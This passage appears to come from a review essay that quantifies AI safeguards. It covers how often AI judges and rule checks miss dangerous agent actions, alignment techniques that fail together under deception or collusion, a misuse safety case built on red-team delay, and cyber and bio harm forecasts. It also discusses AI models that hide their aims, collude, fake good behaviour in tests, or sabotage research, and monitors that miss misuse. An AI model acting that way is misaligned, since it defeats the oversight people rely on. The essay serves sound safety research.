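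Yang summarises the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is how many independent layers, each with the group's typical miss rate, would produce the observed joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate).

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges in the table score ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, and the rules and a judge score about 2.1. Two independent layers would score 2, and two equally accurate layers that always failed together would score 1. If one layer is much less accurate than the other, even complete overlap gives a score above 1, so Yang reports this minimum score beside each result.

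The count also depends on how to treat a verdict that sends an action to a human reviewer. The percentages above count it as a catch, which assumes the reviewer catches everything. On that count, all four judges together missed five of the 560 actions, and the rules combined with any one judge missed between two and ten. If nobody is there to review the action, the verdict should count as a miss. The four judges then missed 19, and the rules combined with any one judge missed between 7 and 14. A company with a good review team might therefore choose differently from a company without one.

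### Accuracy alone did not predict added value

Yang also added different checks to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the additional dangerous actions each one caught. On the stricter count, the rules caught 86 across the four groups, while a fourth judge caught 22. Yet the rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions on their own and the judges missed 13.3% on average, so the two kinds of check would have looked about equally useful if tested only on their own.

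Adding a pack of cloud computing rules cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack added no catches to any of the four groups, because the judges were already catching the same actions. A developer that reported only the rules' miss rate would have claimed an improvement that made no difference to the whole system.

Besides being independent, a layer must miss few dangerous actions to have a large reduction factor. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself and added only nine catches across the four groups. On one collection of actions, mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure, the main rules missed 53%, which would give them a factor of about two even if they were fully independent.

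The results for the rules are less certain than they look. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge in the table, so the 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's formal test did not establish that the errors were independent. Yang had also developed the rule system, tuned it on one of the three collections, and patched it after finding gaps in another. On a set of risky scripts from a different team, every check missed most cases, and the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

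Nobody in the experiment adapted to the checks, so the results don't measure protection against a determined attacker. Yang cites an earlier study by Alotaibi and colleagues that included an adapting attacker. In that study, all 15 measurable pairs of defences tended to fail together. Those defences all depended on the same model, though, so we can't tell from comparing the two studies how much the attacker contributed to these shared failures.

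### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Nobody can yet count joint failures this way for methods meant to keep much more capable AI systems safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) instead considers which conditions might defeat several methods at once. It starts with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

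They then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities, a model that learns early in training to hide its aims, AI systems colluding with each other, and a model that behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. In one, people rate a model's answers. In another, an AI system rates them using written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and that the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer that used all three and multiplied their reduction factors would therefore probably greatly overestimate how much they reduce risk.

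Two other techniques overlap much less. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a deceptive model but might fail if the debaters collude, and that representation engineering has the opposite strengths. The pair is therefore attractive if developers can combine them, which is still an open question.

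Dung and Mai would often give research priority to a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods. Yang's results partly support this, since adding the rules helped more than adding a fourth judge. But the crude list of patterns shows that an unusual technique also has to work reasonably well.

These are arguments from the literature, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a person splits tasks among AI systems and trains a new system on the results. Dung and Mai's table lists this technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The inconsistency matters because they rank iterated amplification among the most promising techniques for having so few weaknesses.

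The table also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from it. Debate and representation engineering, for example, are both vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. If that condition had a 5% chance of occurring and always defeated both, their joint reduction factor could not exceed 20. If the chance were 0.1%, the limit would be 1,000.

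## An AI misuse safety case that turns safeguards into expected harm

Someone trying to misuse an AI model can try again after a refusal, so a safeguard that blocks most requests may only slow them down. Its benefit then depends on how long they are willing to keep going. An analyst can describe a relief valve in a chemical plant with one failure rate because it either opens or sticks, but one rate may not be enough to describe this kind of safeguard.

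*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The team included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer measures how much time a misuser loses to its safeguards, converts that time into expected harm per year, and argues that the harm the assistant adds stays below a limit.

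### Five safeguards, one unit

The hypothetical developer uses several kinds of safeguard, and each can cost a misuser time:

| Safeguard | How it takes up time |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The assistant declines harmful requests, so the misuser has to keep trying |
| Classifiers | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers, and log each incident |
| Account bans | A user who keeps making suspicious requests loses the account |
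| Identity checks | A banned user has trouble opening another account |
| Rapid patching | The developer updates its models every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses |

The developer also pays people who report weaknesses, and reports the worst users to the police.

To measure the lost time, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps a misuser would want help with. Paid testers, known as a red team, then try to get useful answers from the assistant. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The scores give a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

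Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time probing the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get past the identity checks, and the developer uses its results to set the penalty. If replacing an account takes five days and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 15 days to that tester's time.

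Clymer and colleagues want the testers to do better than real misusers, so that the measured delay is an underestimate. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The testers are more skilled than a novice, earn bonuses for success, and can start with whichever requests look easiest. They own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass.

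The main test covers refusal training, classifiers and patching together, so it doesn't show how much delay each one causes. A developer could measure the delay from refusal training by repeating the test without it, but the result would depend on which other safeguards were in place, as it did in the chemical plant.

### From lost time to expected deaths

Specialists also estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage each success causes, how long people persist before giving up, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of time. An attempt counts only if somebody spends more than two weeks on it. The model then multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the harm per success, much as Anterola and colleagues do.

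The average weights each length of time by the share of people who persist that long. The expected harm is *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the harm per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of people's time budgets.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*). Suppose somebody could make 60 requests in a month with an unguarded assistant, and the safeguards add another month to the work of getting those 60 answers. After two months, this person has the same chance of success that they would otherwise have had after one. Clymer and colleagues write this as

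*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*),

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a person makes per month, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the safeguards cost. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant at all.

Equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant, appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for people who have the unguarded assistant. The definitions just above it include a curve for people with no assistant, which is almost certainly the one the team meant. As printed, the equation would give an unguarded assistant an uplift of zero, and any safeguard that worked would make the uplift negative.

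An invented example shows how the corrected version works. There are 20 attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Of those who try, 60% give up after one month, 30% after three months and 10% after six. With an unguarded assistant, their chance of success is 1% after one month of effective work, then rises each month to 3%, 5%, 7%, 8.5% and finally 10% after six. The safeguards take up a fixed amount of time at the start of each attempt.

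| Gives up after | Share of people | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguards cost one month | Safeguards cost two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 8.5% | 7% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 50 | 620 | 350 | 200 |
| **Uplift** | | | 570 | 300 | 150 |

For the unguarded assistant, the average chance of success is (0.6 × 1%) + (0.3 × 5%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 3.1%. Multiplying this by 20 attempts and 1,000 deaths gives 620 expected deaths.

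### What a month of delay is worth

The first month of delay prevents 270 deaths and the second prevents 150. The difference comes entirely from the people who give up after one month. The first month stops all of them, which prevents 120 deaths, so the second has no further effect on them. Each month also prevents 150 of the deaths that everyone else would cause.

An extra month of delay doesn't always lose value in this way. If all 20 attempts lasted six months, the first and second months of delay would each prevent 300 deaths, and the third would prevent 400. The safeguards can all be measured in lost time, but a month of delay doesn't prevent a fixed number of deaths. A developer that reports only "two months of delay" leaves out the information about misusers that readers need to judge the benefit.

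The pattern of delay matters too. Suppose the safeguards double the time everything takes instead of adding a month at the start, perhaps because patching forces people to start looking for a weakness again. If progress within each month is steady, expected deaths fall to 280, compared with 350 for the fixed month. People who give up quickly now cause 60 deaths a year instead of none, but deaths caused by the most patient fall from 170 to 100. A developer worried about a few determined people should therefore care more about delays that recur.

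### Fixed attempts, and time as the only channel

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. The two that matter most for comparing safeguards are that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

A capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, expected deaths with the one-month safeguards would rise from 350 to 525. Without the assistant, there would still be 20 attempts and 50 deaths, so the uplift would be 475 deaths instead of 300. A cautious developer could use the higher number but would need some evidence about how many people the assistant attracts.

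The same assumption leaves out deterrence. Reporting a user to the police can end an attempt or discourage others from starting, and neither effect is a delay. If arrests stopped a tenth of attempts, they would prevent 35 of the 350 deaths, but the model would not count those lives. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a fuller method for counter-terrorism. It divides the benefit of a measure into three parts: fewer attacks, a lower chance that each succeeds, and less damage from those that do. Lost time accounts for only the second of these.

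Leaving out arrests is harmless if the developer wants to show that its risk is below a limit, because the true risk is then lower than the estimate. But it can mislead a developer who is choosing between safeguards, because a programme that works mainly by catching people would look worse than a classifier that merely delays them. Cautious assumptions like this one are therefore much safer for judging whether safeguards are sufficient than for ranking them.

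The model also assumes that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and that extra requests in a day wouldn't help them. Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the daily number of requests high enough to cover the whole attempt. That makes sense for a person whose work outside the conversation takes weeks, but it would be harder to justify for someone using the assistant to run many tasks at once.

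### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Real users may find weaknesses that the testers missed. The safety case therefore commits the developer to releasing the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the limit, continuing to test it after release, and, if the risk rises dangerously, correcting it within a month. If better safeguards don't work, the developer restricts access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk rises gradually because people still need time to finish their attempts. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit. The printed pseudocode appears to double-count progress made before the failure, which would make the simulated risk too high and the available time too short.

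The invented population leaves less time to respond. If the limit is an uplift of 400 deaths a year and the safeguards, which had delayed everybody by a month, stop working, the people who give up after a month can now make progress, and the yearly rate crosses the limit within 25 days. A developer that took a month to respond would be too late. With a limit of 500, it would have more than two and a half months. The permitted response time depends on how quickly the least patient people can do harm, which is one of the hardest things to estimate.

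The simulation also assumes that a newly found weakness doesn't change when people make their attempts. Misusers who waited for such a weakness would undo much of the safeguards' benefit. Suppose the safeguards add a month to each attempt for most of the year but fail completely for one month, and each attempt faces the conditions of the month in which it starts. About 373 people die if attempts are spread evenly over the year, compared with 485 if half of them start in the month when the safeguards fail.

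### Cockpit doors and air marshals

In aviation security, governments also have to choose between very different measures against people who can change their plans. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors and greatly expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* compares the two by cost per life saved.

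They assumed that without the new security measures, an attack on the scale of September 11 would happen once every ten years, which is about 300 deaths a year. They guessed that checks before boarding would remove half of this risk. They divided the other half equally between cockpit doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, about 16.7% each. But they assumed marshals would be on only 10% of the flights that hijackers chose, so they cut the marshals' share to about 1.7%.

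| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Risk reduction | 16.7% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail.

The equal split is a guess, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as doors, so they would have to prevent 22.5 times as many deaths to match the doors' cost per life saved. The assumed attack rate doesn't affect the ranking. If such an attack happened once a century, both measures would cost ten times as much per life saved, and the doors would still pass at $8 million.

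Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, replaced the split with a model in which hijackers have to get past every layer. They deliberately chose low success rates for most layers, including 10% for each of 11 checks before boarding. Without marshals, armed pilots or a second cockpit barrier, the other layers still stopped 93% of hijackings in the model. Adding marshals raised this by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the barrier, a light gate that protects the cockpit while the main door is open, raised it by about five points at roughly a hundredth of the cost of marshals.

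They then calculated how high the attack rate would have to be for each measure to pay for itself, so they didn't need to estimate the actual rate. If a successful attack did $50 billion of damage, the barrier would be worth its cost if there would otherwise be at least one successful attack every 200 years. The marshals would be worth theirs only if there would otherwise be more than two a year. That figure rounds the marshals' contribution up from 0.6 percentage points to 1; without the rounding, the threshold would be four a year. In a later study that compared a wider range of measures, Stewart and Mueller again found that the marshals did not justify their cost, while police work and sniffer dogs did.

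An AI developer could use the same method, since nobody knows how many people will try to misuse its model. In the invented example, the first month of delay prevents 13.5 deaths per attempt. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and a life is worth $10 million, they pay for themselves as long as there is at least one attempt every 2.7 years. Arguing about whether attempts are more frequent than this is easier than agreeing on an exact rate.

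### Opponents who change their plans

Cockpit doors don't stop bombs, but Stewart and Mueller's first comparison counted only hijackings like those of September 11. In effect, they assumed that terrorists who couldn't hijack an aircraft would do nothing else. If the terrorists switched to attacks that killed half as many people, the doors would save 25 lives a year at $1.6 million each. The doors would still be good value, but a more expensive measure might not be worth its cost after the same correction.

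Critics of homeland security scoring had made a broader version of this objection. US agencies often calculated terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, meaning the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that this product ignores correlations between its parts. Attackers prefer weak targets, so the chance of an attack depends on the defences. He also argued that the scores can't identify the best way to divide a budget. In *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, Cox (2009) raised similar concerns about a US Navy tool that ranks sets of protective measures by their risk reduction scores.

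Cox's alternative is a two-level model. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against the response to it.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which this changes the decision. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The obvious choice is to cut the deaths from B to 100,000, since B is more likely to succeed.

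But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. B has a 60% chance of working, in which case he uses it. Otherwise, he switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 expected lives, while defending partly against both saves 576,000. The defender's original estimates were correct, but they left out what the attacker could learn before acting. AI misusers can learn in a similar way, by trying an assistant before they commit much time or money to a plan.

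The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion about the US government's own methods. It found the department's models of floods and earthquakes close to the state of the art, but said the department should not use the simple product for terrorism.

The committee also criticised a score for the security of groups of buildings. In one example, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, which the department described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The National Research Council asked whether this meant 31% fewer casualties, 31% less financial loss or something else. It also noted that 20% errors in the two scores could reverse their order. Lost time is a better unit than this index, since the safety case at least explains how to convert it into harm.

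In their 2013 paper, Stewart and Mueller answered the argument about adaptation by citing interviews and court records that portray many terrorists as poor planners with little ability to learn. They also suggested that terrorists' choice of target is often close to random from the defender's point of view. Clymer and colleagues' novices might be similar. But a novice can exploit a weakness that someone more capable has already shared, so this reply is less reassuring for AI than for aviation.

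### Switching to another model

Misusers can also switch to a different assistant. In tests of how much models help with fraud, AISI found that current text models gave limited practical help overall, but "uncensored" models with downloadable weights gave noticeably more than models trained to be safe. A developer can make its own assistant very hard to misuse without affecting these models.

Cox's two-level approach is easy to apply to the invented example. Suppose a freely available model gives people half the chance of success that the unguarded assistant would, and everyone picks whichever option is better for the time they have.

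| Time the safeguards cost | Expected deaths if nobody switches | Expected deaths if people switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 620 |
| 1 month | 350 | 410 |
| 2 months | 200 | 350 |
| 3 months | 100 | 310 |

The second month of delay now prevents 60 deaths instead of 150. After three months, nobody gains from using the developer's assistant, so further delay has no benefit. The original formula assumes that people keep struggling with the safeguards even when they would do better to ignore the assistant. With six months of delay, it therefore predicts no deaths, fewer than the 50 that would happen if the assistant didn't exist.

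The other model's arrival also makes the developer look safer, even though it raises expected deaths. With one month of delay, expected deaths rise from 350 to 410. But expected deaths without the developer's assistant rise from 50 to 310, so the developer's uplift falls from 300 to 100.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want uplift to be a core metric for AI safety, and measure it against what people can already do with conventional tools. If the free AI model doesn't count as a conventional tool, the uplift is 360 instead of 100. The figure of 100 is appropriate for deciding whether withdrawing this one assistant would help, while 360 is better for a regulator that could set rules for both models.

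### Resilience in the same equation

A government can also reduce the harm from misuse without changing any AI model, for example by strengthening essential services against cyberattacks or preparing hospitals for an epidemic. Clymer and colleagues leave such resilience measures out of their safety case but explain where they would fit. The measures lower either the harm from each successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, with or without an AI assistant, rather than increasing the time that misusers lose to safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise describes resilience as another way to show that a release is safe.

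Suppose the hypothetical developer's safeguards already delay misusers by a month. The developer could pay to add a second month of delay, or the government could spend the same money on emergency care that halves the deaths from each successful attempt.

| Option | Expected deaths | Uplift | Expected deaths if people can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards | 350 | 300 | 410 |
| Second month of delay | 200 | 150 | 350 |
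| Better emergency care | 175 | 150 | 205 |

The two options tie on uplift, but emergency care prevents 25 more deaths in total because it also helps victims of attacks that involve no AI, which uplift doesn't count. If attackers can switch to another model, emergency care has a much larger advantage because it works whichever assistant they used.

This is probably the most useful comparison the model allows, because a test of refusal rates could never show that a hospital programme was a better use of money than another classifier. The result still depends on an estimate that emergency care would halve the deaths, and a developer can't rely on a public programme that the government might cancel.

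The National Research Council would accept this kind of comparison more readily than a single ranking of all dangers. It concluded that, with the methods available in 2010, a common metric for risks as different as terrorism and natural disasters was impractical and likely to mislead. It was more optimistic about comparing options for managing risk, since one investment might help against several dangers. The misuse model compares options for one route to harm at a time.

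### Fast harm and misaligned models

Lost time is a good measure of protection only if harm takes a long time to prepare. Someone who needs six months of help gives the developer many chances to notice a problem, fix a weakness or close an account, but if one answer is enough, the damage may be done before the next daily update. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests could do serious damage, and they leave such cases as an open question.

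The method also works less well when there are many ways to do harm. A biological attack might involve a fairly well-defined series of steps, but there are countless kinds of malicious software, and no set of test requests could cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would still need to support that inference with evidence or expert opinion.

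Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, fit the equation poorly for a different reason. The equation describes a person with limited time who gives up when it runs out. An AI system that wanted to sabotage its developer's research might never give up, and it wouldn't need to get around its own refusals. A monitor might still catch it and training might change its aims, but neither benefit is measured in months of lost time.

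Misalignment could also undermine the estimate for human misuse, because the safety case assumes the assistant behaves the same in tests as after release. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model was unlikely to have a goal that involved helping novices cause this particular harm, and that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first argument still looks reasonable, but the second needs checking for each new model because newer ones are better at recognising tests.

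Even for slow misuse by people, Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The red team can measure the delay safeguards cause, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the deaths per successful attempt and how long people will keep trying. How much confidence a safety case deserves is therefore separate from the risk it estimates. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn that combining many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

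## Scenario models and expert forecasts of AI harm

Testing a model cannot measure some quantities, such as how many people will attempt an attack. Analysts usually estimate these through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Researchers have used it to estimate the yearly cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. Almost none of these estimates isolates the effect of a single safeguard.

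### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a six-step method for producing such estimates. The first step is to choose a scenario by specifying an attacker, a target and a method. For example, criminal gangs might extort small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

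The analyst then splits the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, such as breaking into a network and then taking over other machines on it. Third, the analyst uses incident data and case studies to estimate a baseline, which is the value of every factor in a world with little or no AI.

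Next, the analyst chooses an indicator of what AI can do, such as a benchmark score. Experts estimate how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty, giving a range as well as a best guess. They answer alone, discuss each other's answers, and then answer again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Finally, a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

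With invented best guesses for the ransomware gangs, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$50 million** | **$172.8 million** |

No factor even doubles, but the expected damage more than triples.

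Once the experts have linked benchmark scores to the four factors, an analyst can estimate a new model's risk from its scores. Murray and colleagues want developers to be able to say, for example, that they are 90% confident a model's expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. They designed the method for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They don't claim it works for more diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market.

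### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud to attacks on infrastructure. Their indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking tasks. A Delphi study with nine cybersecurity experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the team used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

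In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected harm above the baseline. The estimates rose further for an AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. In some scenarios AI raised the harm mainly by allowing more attacks, and in others by making each attack more successful or more damaging. It helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

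The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a 20% chance of success can rise at most fivefold, while the number of attempts could rise a hundredfold. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Because the factors multiply, disagreement about one factor is enough to make the total very uncertain. If one expert thinks AI will double the number of attempts and another thinks it will multiply them by 20, their totals differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

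The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower. The gap widened for harder tasks. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, which a reader could mistake for knowing more. Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Similarly, Yang's AI judges often missed the same dangerous actions.

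### Where a safeguard would fit

The four factors do show what different safeguards would have to change. Suppose that three safeguards could each cancel AI's effect on one factor in the ransomware example:

| Safeguard | Factor returned to baseline | Expected damage per year | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $172.8 million | |
| Identity checks | Number of gangs | $144 million | $28.8 million |
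| Misuse monitor | Attempts per gang | $115.2 million | $57.6 million |
| Refusal training | Chance of success | $108 million | $64.8 million |

Murray and colleagues' main results compare attackers who have no AI, current AI or AI that has mastered the benchmarks, but not attackers using the same AI with and without a safeguard. A defender could use their finding about the stages where AI helps most to decide where to look, but safeguards wouldn't necessarily work best at those stages. For example, AI might help a great deal with writing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, but a classifier would struggle to tell a request for such an email from a request for an ordinary one.

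Predicting risk from a benchmark score also hides the effect of some safeguards. If a developer introduces identity checks, its model's score doesn't change, so the predicted risk stays the same. The analyst needs another variable for how much of the model's capability attackers can use.

### Release conditions in dollars

Anterola and colleagues add such a term, which they call an exposure multiplier, to their model of cyber risk. The multiplier is the harm an AI model enables under a given release condition, divided by the harm it would enable if anyone could use it through a public service.

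They start by dividing their estimate of global cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many additional attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause. Large companies, for instance, face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year in their baseline. The model adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed and do $4 million of damage each, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. Applying the multipliers to each kind of attacker gives:

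| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted access is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for state-level ones, who could pose as legitimate customers.

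Adding filters to a public service would prevent an estimated $28.6 billion of harm a year, while restricting the service to vetted users would prevent $67.6 billion. This is close to the comparison an AI developer needs, but the ranking comes directly from the multipliers, which Anterola and colleagues guessed. The cybercrime model determines the dollar amounts but has almost no effect on which release condition looks safest.

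Anterola and colleagues say this openly and treat the multipliers as targets for auditors to check. They also explain what an audit would have to measure:

exposure multiplier = (access × capability × throughput × detection failure) + leakage.

Access is the share of attackers who can use the model, which identity checks reduce. Capability is how much of the model's ability they can still use, which refusal training should reduce. Throughput depends on usage limits, and detection failure is the share of misuse that a monitor misses. Leakage covers ways around all of these safeguards, such as stealing the weights.

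Suppose 20% of attackers pass the identity checks, refusals leave half the model's capability, usage limits leave half the volume, and the monitor misses 20% of misuse. The product is 1%. If leakage adds 0.5%, the multiplier is 1.5%, which reduces $67.9 billion to about $1 billion. Halving the monitor's misses would prevent another $340 million a year. Even a perfect monitor would leave the 0.5% from leakage.

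The formula can therefore compare training changes, monitoring and access controls if someone measures its terms. Like the reduction factors for a chemical plant, it could overstate the protection if the safeguards fail together. For example, someone who can buy a convincing false identity is probably also better than average at hiding from a monitor.

### How solid are the dollars?

The $67.9 billion estimate includes only harm from additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm from this kind of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from less skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

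The 60% success rate is another weak point. It comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of a ransomware attack, taken from Murray and colleagues' cyber study, and got 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold difference as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from ransomware and data theft against large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

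Most of the total doesn't depend on that simulation. A model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion by their estimate, because phishing and other low-skill crime account for most of the harm.

Anterola and colleagues nevertheless base their proposed safety threshold on the simulation, not on the dollar estimates of harm. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete the attack within a fixed computing budget. They say this rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. That is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but it means the common dollar scale shows why the rule matters without determining when it applies.

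### No number for biology, and no harm for automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't fill in the numbers. Analysts can check a cybercrime model against records of attempts, successes and losses, whereas sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that no such records exist. Experts could estimate the numbers, but no one could check their estimates against outcomes. Anterola and colleagues also looked for a test of AI models that covers the whole process, that several organisations have validated and that models haven't saturated, and found none.

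They suggest that a future threshold could apply when AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, provided the increase comes from the difficult practical stages. They argue that progress at the easier, information-based stages could leave the overall chance unchanged. That isn't quite right, because the overall chance is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of completing the planning and a 1% chance of completing the practical work. If AI raises the 40% to 80%, the overall chance doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, an increase of only 0.4 percentage points. Whether the planning help matters therefore depends on whether the threshold uses a ratio or a difference.

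Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for automated AI research by the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate for a year, and OpenAI's is roughly five times the normal rate for "several months". If several months means three, both produce one extra year of progress, since (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 and (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a shared threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. Claude Mythos Preview didn't cross it, because Anthropic's models had improved at about 2.7 times their earlier rate over the preceding 134 days, according to a score that combines several benchmarks.

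Here a common unit makes two companies' rules comparable, but the shared threshold leaves out part of what the rules had in common. A company that kept up 2.7 times the normal rate of progress for a year would gain 1.7 extra years of progress. That is well past the level Anthropic set, but it would never cross the shared threshold.

A regulator could compare cybercrime losses with deaths by putting a price on a life, as transport agencies do. It has no similar way to convert a doubling in the speed of AI research into deaths, because nobody has a reliable model of what the extra speed would lead to. It could set a separate limit for each area, but these limits wouldn't help it decide whether to spend its next million dollars on fighting cybercrime or overseeing automated research.

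### Forecasts of an epidemic

Other researchers have asked people to forecast the biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI and safeguards.

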